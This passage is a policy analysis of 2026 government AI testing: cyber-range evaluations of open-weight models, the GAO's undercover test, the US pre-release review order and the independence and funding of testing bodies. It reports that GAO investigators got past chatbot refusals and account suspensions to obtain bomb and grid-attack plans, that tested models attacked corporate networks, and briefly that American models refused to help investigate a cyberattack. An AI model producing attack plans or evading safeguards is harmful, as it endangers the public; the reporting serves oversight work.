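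UK AISI's separate test of DeepSeek V4 Pro provides a partial check. AISI also tested GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures each model's lag by finding the older closed model that scored about the same. On 70 isolated exercises, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it, and GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. Both models lagged further on the corporate range. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best American model even at its release.

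AISI concluded that the best open-weight models trailed frontier models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It trusts the results from isolated exercises more than those from cyber ranges, because it has many exercises and only a few ranges. The older models used for comparison all predate Mythos Preview, so AISI did not claim that open-weight models would match that model's jump in capability as quickly.

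### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, so defenders had a few days' warning before anyone could download the model. The testers ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

The first test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, contains 41 vulnerabilities found since 2023 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, in stages that run from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses on the target. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 on 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

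The second test was The Last Ones, the corporate range. These are the results from CAISI and AISI, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt:

| Model | Weights | Attempts that took over the network | Average steps completed, of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | 6 of 10 | Not given |
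| GLM-5.2 | Open | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Release planned at time of test | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them succeeded in seven of ten attempts. If two models were equally able, a gap as large as seven successes to one would occur only about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so Kimi K3 was almost certainly weaker than the best American models on this range.

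The absolute result is more worrying than the ranking. In April, AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success on this range that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, given initial access. About three and a half months later, the joint assessment drew the same conclusion about Kimi K3. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but Moonshot was about to let anyone download Kimi K3. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

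Several features of the comparison could bias it, and they do not all favour the same side:

- **Safeguards.** The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models, which makes these models look more useful to criminals than their public versions are.
- **Effort.** AISI made no special attempt to bring out the full ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Kimi K3 had less testing still.
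- **Narrow coverage.** Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more kinds of task. A model that happens to be bad at attacking V8 would look bad at hacking in general.
- **Leaked answers.** ExploitBench is public, so some models may have seen more about its flaws in training, but the published results don't show which.

Cost also matters to an attacker, and comparisons with equal numbers of tokens leave it out. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only if the weaker model sometimes got past the steps where it tends to get stuck. The estimates use advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through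 other suppliers, so real costs could differ.

CAISI also has a national interest in the results. In a letter to the White House, US senator Ted Budd praised its DeepSeek research for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Budd, 2026). UK AISI's part in the Kimi K3 work makes a distorted result less likely, as does the use of a public benchmark, which lets others repeat the test. But CAISI and UK AISI are close allies and share methods, so they could make the same mistakes.

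### The GAO's undercover test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested AI companies' safeguards without special access. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning attacks. GAO released the results on 18 November in a report titled *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*.

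GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four chatbots that were most popular in April 2026, according to usage statistics. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO then randomly assigned each chatbot to a scenario and labelled it with a letter so that readers could not tell which chatbot produced which results.

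All four produced plans that GAO considered feasible, each in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but did not carry them out. Chatbots refused requests or removed information, and companies suspended accounts, but the investigators got round these measures with common techniques.

GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots assembled it into a plan within hours, while a person would have needed weeks or months. That comparison is the weakest part of the published case because the summary describes no control group of people attempting the same task with a search engine. GAO also noted that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. An experienced investigator may have supplied much of the skill.

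Each chatbot faced only one scenario, so the results cannot show which had the best safeguards. A chatbot that resisted for longer might have had a harder subject. In these cases, and with that spring's models, none of the four companies' protections was enough to stop a determined user.

The GAO test complements UK AISI's work with OpenAI, which AISI did with account bans switched off. AISI concluded that bans would probably catch someone trying to develop a universal attack, meaning one that works on many kinds of request. GAO's investigators were actually suspended and carried on. The two findings are compatible, because AISI's was about universal attacks on biological safeguards. But the GAO result is a reason for caution about counting account bans as a strong barrier, since an investigator needed only enough answers for one plan.

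The companies' response was fairly vague. According to Bot Mutiny, their officials generally said they would keep improving safety. Unlike the 2025 accounts, Bot Mutiny does not identify a specific flaw that anyone fixed.

### Three kinds of effect

Government tests can help fix flaws, inform officials or change releases, and a testing body could do well at one of these while failing at the others. The public evidence is strongest for fixed flaws. OpenAI's one-day repair followed a clear sequence of test, report and change, and Anthropic's new architecture was a direct response to a government jailbreak. There is no public, independent proof that the repairs lasted.

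The evidence that officials are better informed is more indirect. AISI says it tracks hacking ability to help governments prepare, and the National Cyber Security Centre has published guidance on using AI models to find vulnerabilities. AISI also says the jumps in ability it measured in April prompted international warnings about cyber risk. Much of the advice to organisations, such as installing updates and controlling who has access, would have been sensible anyway, so it is hard to say what the measurements added.

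In June, US Senator Budd wrote a letter protesting against reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The letter shows that he had read CAISI's work on DeepSeek and found it useful, but it doesn't show that a test improved a government decision. The most important briefings are probably private or classified, so outsiders cannot judge them.

The hardest question to answer is whether government tests have changed a release. The closest public evidence is a sentence in Ticong, which says Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review. If the review caused the restriction, that would be a major effect, but the article does not say what the review found or who decided on the restriction, and Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative.

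The White House has also intervened without pointing to a published test result. In spring 2026 it opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House was concerned about national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well as its other users. The concern about computing power would apply even to a harmless model. Government testing may have informed the security concern, but so might Anthropic's own announcement that the model could exploit flaws in major operating systems.

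A test can also change what a company releases without delaying it. UK AISI's findings led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards while it was preparing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, so customers received better-protected products. This is well supported, but it is another example of flaws being fixed and doesn't show that a government test has led a company to postpone or cancel a launch.

In May 2026, NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. That total does not show how many evaluations found a problem, how many problems developers fixed, or whether any official acted on the results. A quick run of public benchmarks and a two-month attack on a product can each count as one evaluation. The total also combines tests with different purposes. An evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, could succeed completely by informing American buyers, even if DeepSeek made no changes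 in response.

More useful figures would include the number of serious flaws reported, the share that developers fixed, how long the fixes took and how many fixes withstood a second attack. Testers who measure hacking ability could record what they expect attackers to be able to do and later compare this with real attacks. Even then, a fall in the number of flaws could mean either that the products had improved or that the testers had become worse at finding them.

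## How does the US review of models before release work, and who sees the results?

A developer that takes part in the US review gives the government an unreleased model for up to 30 days before any other organisation gets it. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model's hacking ability is above a classified threshold. Taking part is voluntary, and Executive Order 14409, which set up the review, doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The White House has not published the detailed rules. Before those rules were ready, the Trump administration intervened in two model releases by other means, once with a legal order and once with a request.

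### What the executive order provides

The outline of the review is public, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Suppose a company has nearly finished a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and wants to take part:

1. The company asks the government whether its model is a *covered frontier model*, meaning one above the classified threshold. Officials assess the model with secret benchmarks, for which the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share responsibility.
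2. The NSA's director decides. The director consults the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement.
3. If the model is covered, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its intellectual property and guard against leaks.
4. The company and the government together choose *trusted partners*, organisations that get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.
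5. The company releases the model more widely.

The order places the 30 days before release to trusted partners, though some news reports describe them as a wait before public release. A slow review would therefore delay defenders first. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for the review, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

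The NSA director's decision is only about how capable the model is. The order sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release.

Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention telling Congress or the public. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is above the threshold, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually can for federal standards. A developer who knew the threshold could hold a model's score just below it, which is a reason for secrecy. But secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company.

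The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal website, argues that Trump would have needed a new law, or an existing power that the order does not invoke, to create such a requirement. However, the disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

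The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary review could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow, and could miss risks if it is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

The NSA is also a likely user of the models it reviews. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".

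### The unpublished framework

Trump gave the agencies until 1 August to turn this outline into a voluntary framework with working rules. They finished on time, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

The order told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", but Semafor reported on 4 August that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing that day. Officials may have discussed parts of it with them earlier. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way, so little in it may have surprised the companies.

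Nvidia and Microsoft also attended the briefing, according to *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026). That article, from the news agency AFP, cites an Axios report that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that open models are exempt. The order itself does not distinguish between open and closed models.

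If these reports are right, the framework leaves out the releases that nobody can reverse, for which a review beforehand would be especially useful.

In practice, the exemption leaves a smaller gap for now. UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, which gives defenders some time to prepare with closed models of similar ability. Chinese developers were also unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to the NSA. The exemption matters most for American companies developing open models, such as Meta and Nvidia, and it would matter more if the lag shrank.

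AFP suggests the purpose is to help American companies compete with China. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that a voluntary framework that covers only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

The NSA seems to want broader access than this. The two positions may be compatible, because the NSA can download an open-weight model after its release like anyone else. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 August that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in the review. Without a list of participants, outsiders don't know whether any model has yet gone through all five steps.

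The framework was still private on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner, of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December, there was no public sign that the framework had been published.

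### The September accord

The administration has been more open about a separate agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on how the companies would police themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

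The review had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do. By 31 December, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

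These dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to find out what the auditor learned. The companies have set no date for finishing the audits and have made no dated commitment to publish the results. The accord does not replace the NSA's review, because it does not require auditors to test how well a model can hack.

### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June, seven weeks before the framework was ready, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was a legal order under export controls, and it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The fullest public account of it comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, which the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published in August.

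The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models worldwide. The restriction on foreigners therefore also cut off American customers, including any who were using the models for defence.

The department first cited an undisclosed national security concern. According to the senators, officials later described it as a narrow finding about a jailbreak. On 26 June, after private negotiations, the department let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

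The senators do not say who found the jailbreak. If a government test found it, this would be the clearest known case of such a test affecting a model's availability. The senators also asked how the administration distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. The distinction matters because testers have found jailbreaks even in well-protected models, so few models could stay on sale if one narrow jailbreak justified a worldwide shutdown.

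### The request to OpenAI

For GPT-5.6, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office instead asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

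OpenAI agreed and launched a limited preview on 26 June. It told users that it had done so at the government's request and had shared the participants' names with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company also said it did not want such arrangements to become the "long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

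GPT-5.6 followed roughly the route in the executive order before the framework existed, going from a government preview to trusted partners to general release. The limited stage lasted about 12 days before the government agreed to end it. That delay is reasonable for a model this capable if officials used the time to check its safeguards, but they have not said what they checked.

### Is the review really voluntary?

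Two think tanks with different politics say the administration has in practice created a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, calls this a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic, and that every future release now faces the threat of export controls.

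The Center for American Progress calls the order to Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the executive order. That overstates the conflict with the text, because the executive order left the Commerce Department's existing powers unchanged. The argument that the order pressures other companies to comply is stronger, because a company that refuses a request knows the government recently shut down a rival's models within hours.

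It is less clear how much this pressure affected OpenAI's decision. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before the order to Anthropic. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway, to stay on good terms with the government or because it had its own concerns about the model.

The system also lacks much of what a licensing law would normally provide, such as a clear standard, a timeline for decisions and a way to appeal. The senators asked the administration for these details, and for the legal basis for any changes to a model that officials demand informally. Such requests are especially hard to challenge in court because the company has formally agreed to them.

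The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law would make the government's power more explicit but also give companies a way to contest its use.

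### Who should do the testing?

The executive order also intensified a dispute inside the government. In May, the Commerce Department had presented CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing. A few weeks later, Trump gave the lead on frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. They must consult the Commerce Department through its standards institute, NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. It also does not list the Commerce Department among those the NSA director consults before deciding that a model is covered.

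A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of that report, which relied on unnamed sources, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Others in the administration complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

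The NSA and CAISI each have a reasonable claim to the work. The NSA knows attack methods that it cannot share with most of CAISI's staff. CAISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, has completed dozens of evaluations and can publish unclassified results. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI the same week Trump signed the order. The two agencies' roles need not conflict, since CAISI must already develop and conduct evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

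But the split can confuse companies. Cairncross's office and the science office made the request about GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. A developer could satisfy one office and still not know whether another would object. The Commerce Department has only an advisory role in the new review, but it can enforce its objections because it controls exports.

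Chris Fall left as CAISI's director in July, only months after he took over. The Commerce Department told CyberScoop that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would be the center's acting director. The department did not explain why Fall left, so his departure is poor evidence about who was winning the dispute.

### Did CAISI start publishing again?

After a pause of about five weeks, CAISI (2026) resumed publishing assessments of Chinese models on 17 July with one of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, although it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

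The joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. NIST also lists an item about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Publication therefore restarted before the agencies had finished the framework.

All known assessments of named models published since the halt are of Chinese systems, and they include American models only for comparison. In its assessment of Kimi K3, for example, CAISI gives an average score for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. A hospital choosing between two American products would learn very little from these assessments.

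Even before June, CAISI had published little about American models apart from its predecessor's joint reports with UK AISI in 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The June instruction may have prevented new reports on American models, but it did not end a regular series.

### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

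The Journal linked the halt to growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A report on where a model's safeguards fail helps anyone who wants to misuse the model, and criminals can use even a ranking to choose which product to try first. Results from classified tests could also reveal what the NSA knows about weaknesses in other countries' systems.

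Republican Senator Ted Budd accepted that the NSA should have a leading role, but wanted CAISI to keep publishing "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests and businesses avoid insecure Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that they consider it the government's "fundamental responsibility" to share how it reviews models before wider release. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) adds that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

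Much of the security argument does not apply to these critics' requests, because they are not asking for the NSA's attack methods. The table separates the kinds of information in dispute.

| Information | Danger of publishing it | Who wants it public | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified test questions and attack methods | High: attackers could copy them, and developers could train models on them | None of these critics | Secret |
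| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Moderate: developers could aim just below it | The five senators want public standards for restricting models, which might include it | Secret |
| Rules of the review framework | Low, if the government removes technical details | The coalition and the senators | Unpublished, though some companies have had a briefing |
| CAISI's results on American models | Moderate: they could guide criminals as well as customers | Budd, where possible | No detailed report known since the June halt |
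| CAISI's results on Chinese open-weight models | Low: anyone can download the models and test them | Budd | Publication resumed in July |

The case for secrecy is weakest for the framework's rules, because a company needs to know who will test its model, for how long and how it can object, and none of this helps an attacker. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the government's briefings. If the framework exempts open models, their developers lose less by not seeing it, but they still need to know that they are exempt. A small company with a closed model is worse off, because it has to decide whether to take part in a review without seeing the rules.

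The arguments for and against publishing results for American models are more evenly balanced. UK AISI regularly publishes how well these models attack its cyber ranges, so similar scores from CAISI would probably give criminals little new help. CAISI could publish a model's score on an unclassified range and keep the details of any weak safeguards private until the developer had fixed them. However, even a bare score from the NSA's classified tests could show which targets the agency had chosen.

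The senators also argue that secrecy helps China, because customers who cannot predict when the government will withdraw an American model may choose a Chinese one. This seems plausible, but the evidence in their letter is fairly weak. They say that one Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the rise could have had other causes. Their second example is a company that used a Chinese model to investigate a cyberattack because American models refused to help. Strict safeguards explain the refusals, and the senators do not show that secret government rules caused them.

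### Would independent assessors help?

One proposal would keep the tests classified but rely less on the NSA. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu also points out that no public criteria exist for choosing trusted partners.

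Liu's first recommendation is to use federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. The Defense Department would choose qualified centers to assess models, and government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check a service before the government authorises it.

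The centers already have secure facilities, staff with the right skills and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so the centers don't depend on money from AI developers. An independent team might also catch ordinary mistakes, which are a real danger in this kind of testing. UK AISI, for example, found errors in its own cyber tests this year.

The centers would be less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and pays for much of their work. A center that often disagreed with the NSA's director might worry about its next contract. Its findings would also stay classified, so the public would have to trust two secret assessments instead of one. The plan would probably reduce technical mistakes more than it reduced political favouritism.

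Liu admits that the extra step would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centers already exist. That may be too optimistic if they have to assess every model. Open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, and the current 30 days already take up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. If an assessor added two weeks, trusted partners could wait more than six weeks for a model that would help them find and repair flaws, while attackers would have two more weeks to catch up.

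The government could avoid most of this delay by having the centers check the benchmarks between releases, when no model is waiting. The centers could repeat a sample of the NSA's assessments after release, and repeat one before release only when the developer disputes the result or the score is close to the threshold. They would find a faulty test more slowly than if they fully checked every model, but trusted partners would rarely have to wait for a check.

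Liu's second recommendation is that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This is easier to support than the first recommendation because early access to a powerful model could give a company a large advantage over its competitors. Ropes & Gray warns that the review may create a privileged tier of companies. The Center for American Progress imagines a worse case, in which the government secretly gives one political party early access before an election.

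Published criteria would make such favouritism easier to spot, though they would not prevent it. Spotting it would be easier still if the government also named the partners it chose. It could withhold a name that would expose a sensitive defence project. NIST would write the criteria once and update them occasionally, so they would add almost no time to each model's review. They might even save time, because a rural hospital or local utility could prepare its application before the next model arrived.

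## What powers, money and independence does a public testing body need?

A public testing body needs enough money to test each important model properly, staff who understand the technology, and protection from the companies and politicians it may embarrass. It or another agency also needs the authority to act on its findings. None of the three best-known bodies has all of this. CAISI has little money and no legal powers. UK AISI has much more money but depends on developers' goodwill, and the EU AI Office has strong powers that it has barely used.

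### The three bodies compared

CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (summer 2026). Congress appropriated $10 million of that. The other $5 million is temporary, because it is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to federal computer systems.

UK AISI has almost six times as much, which would be a little under $90 million, and more than three times the staff. These figures probably overstate the difference in testing, because UK AISI also pays for a good deal of other research. For example, AISI says the alignment research fund it runs with outside partners had reached £27 million by February 2026.

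| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funding, 2026 | About $15 million | Almost six times CAISI's | Not in Transformer's comparison |
| Staff | Transformer gives no headcount | More than three times CAISI's in 2026; more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 | Not in Transformer's comparison |
| Computing | Transformer gives no figure | Transformer gives no figure | Can demand access to the computers that host a developer's model |
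| Legal basis | Commerce secretary's directive | No statute of its own | EU AI Act |
| Can it compel developers? | No | No | Yes, though perhaps not for unreleased models |
| Freedom to publish | Officials halted its model reports in June 2026; those on Chinese models resumed in July | Publishes often, but no law guarantees this | Must protect trade secrets under the AI Act |

UK AISI seems free to publish, since it released two detailed accounts of its own testing incident this autumn. But it is part of a government department, and a minister who disliked its findings could presumably do what American officials did in June.

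Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI, its American counterpart, found. Legal power cannot explain the difference, because neither body can compel a developer to do anything. Money and staff probably explain some of it. The lists may also undercount CAISI's work if some of its findings are classified, and CAISI did find serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

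UK AISI is also better connected within its government than CAISI is. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. CAISI has some of the strongest technical people in Washington, according to Transformer, but officials can more easily ignore them.

### What a test costs

Consider a hypothetical test of one model. It contains 100 tasks, the model attempts each task ten times, and each attempt uses 10 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the cost is:

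100 tasks × 10 attempts × 10 million tokens × $10 per million tokens = $100,000

This covers one set of results for one model, before staff and infrastructure.

More realistic tests cost more. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges, and the hypothetical test would cost $1 million if every attempt used that many. Testing both the launch version and one with reduced safeguards would cost $2 million. Running 40 attempts instead of ten would quadruple the cost, but it would narrow the uncertainty range for a 30% success rate from about 11–60% to about 18–45%.

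If five developers each released four important models a year, running the $2 million test on every model would cost $40 million annually, well over twice CAISI's whole budget.

Actual prices may be much lower. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs $85, which is 85 cents per million tokens. The price is probably this low because a long run consists mostly of text the model has already processed, and developers usually charge less for that. At that price, the annual bill falls from $40 million to $3.4 million. That is still more than a fifth of CAISI's budget, and the newest models may cost more to run than Opus did.

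Testers can also avoid repeating tests unnecessarily. If a model solves an exercise every time, more attempts at it add little. AISI's open-source tool, optstop, keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable.

Staff time is harder to save. Someone has to build the tasks, repair them when they break and check whether the model cheated. If a person spends 15 minutes reviewing the record of each attempt, the 1,000 attempts in the hypothetical test would take 250 hours. The 40 versions tested in a year would take 10,000 hours, or about six people working full-time. AI tools can do a first reading, but testers then have to check the tools.

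A developer could offer the computing for free, as Anthropic did for METR. This would appeal to a small agency, especially before launch, when the model may not have a price yet. But the developer could then limit a test by limiting the free tokens. A public body should be able to pay for its most important tests itself, even if it accepts free access for the rest.

### Hiring from the companies being tested

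It is difficult for a public testing body to recruit skilled staff and remain independent, because many of the people best able to test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them. UK AISI hired leaders from Google DeepMind in its first months. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. A body that refused to hire such people would be formally more independent, but developers could fool it more easily.

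The danger is partly financial, because a former employee may still own shares in the company, or a current tester may hope for a job there. Friendship and old loyalties also matter, as can a grudge against a former employer.

CAISI lost a director in April 2026 over this problem, or at least the suspicion of it. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started on Monday 20 April, and the White House pushed Burns out that Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's account, which relies on unnamed sources. They said officials were concerned that Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, also citing the Post, adds that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked there.

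A Commerce Department official gave a blander explanation, thanking Burns for being willing to serve but saying the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. By this account, the department chose somebody else while Burns was still completing the paperwork.

The two accounts could both be true, and neither includes a complaint about Burns's work. The reported objection was to Anthropic in particular. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and the published accounts mention no objection to that. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, after the company refused to drop contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A concern about conflicts of interest would have been reasonable, since CAISI's director oversees tests of Anthropic's models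 and its rivals'. But the evidence, which comes largely from anonymous sources, suggests that politics mattered more than a general rule about former employees.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. When Fall left in July, the center got its third head in about three months, while the government was deciding how to review the most capable hacking models yet built.

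### Would better rules have helped?

A fixed term would help a director survive a disagreement with the White House, but only if the law also limited the president's grounds for dismissal. But limits that are too strict can keep a bad director in office. A reasonable compromise would let the government dismiss the director for misconduct or poor performance, and require it to give Congress the reasons in writing. The government could still dismiss a director for political reasons, but it would be harder to present the dismissal as routine.

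Recusal rules keep people out of decisions in which they have a personal interest. For example, a former Anthropic researcher could design hacking tests but not score Anthropic's models. This works well for junior staff in a large team, but in a small team it can remove the only person who understands a particular test. Recusal is also awkward for a director with ties to Anthropic, because a harsh report on OpenAI could help Anthropic sell its own models. Recusal alone would not have removed every concern about Burns.

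Recusal would work better if combined with a duty to sell shares in AI companies and a second reviewer who has no link to the developer. A waiting period before testers can join a company they have tested would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. But too long a period will put off the people the government most needs, so it should probably cover only companies whose models the person recently tested.

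An agency that relies on a short-term loan cannot safely offer a specialist a permanent job or commit to a three-year project to build cyber ranges. Congress could protect the agency's budget by appropriating money for several years at a time. That would also make it harder to punish the agency for an unwelcome finding, though a future Congress could still cut the funding.

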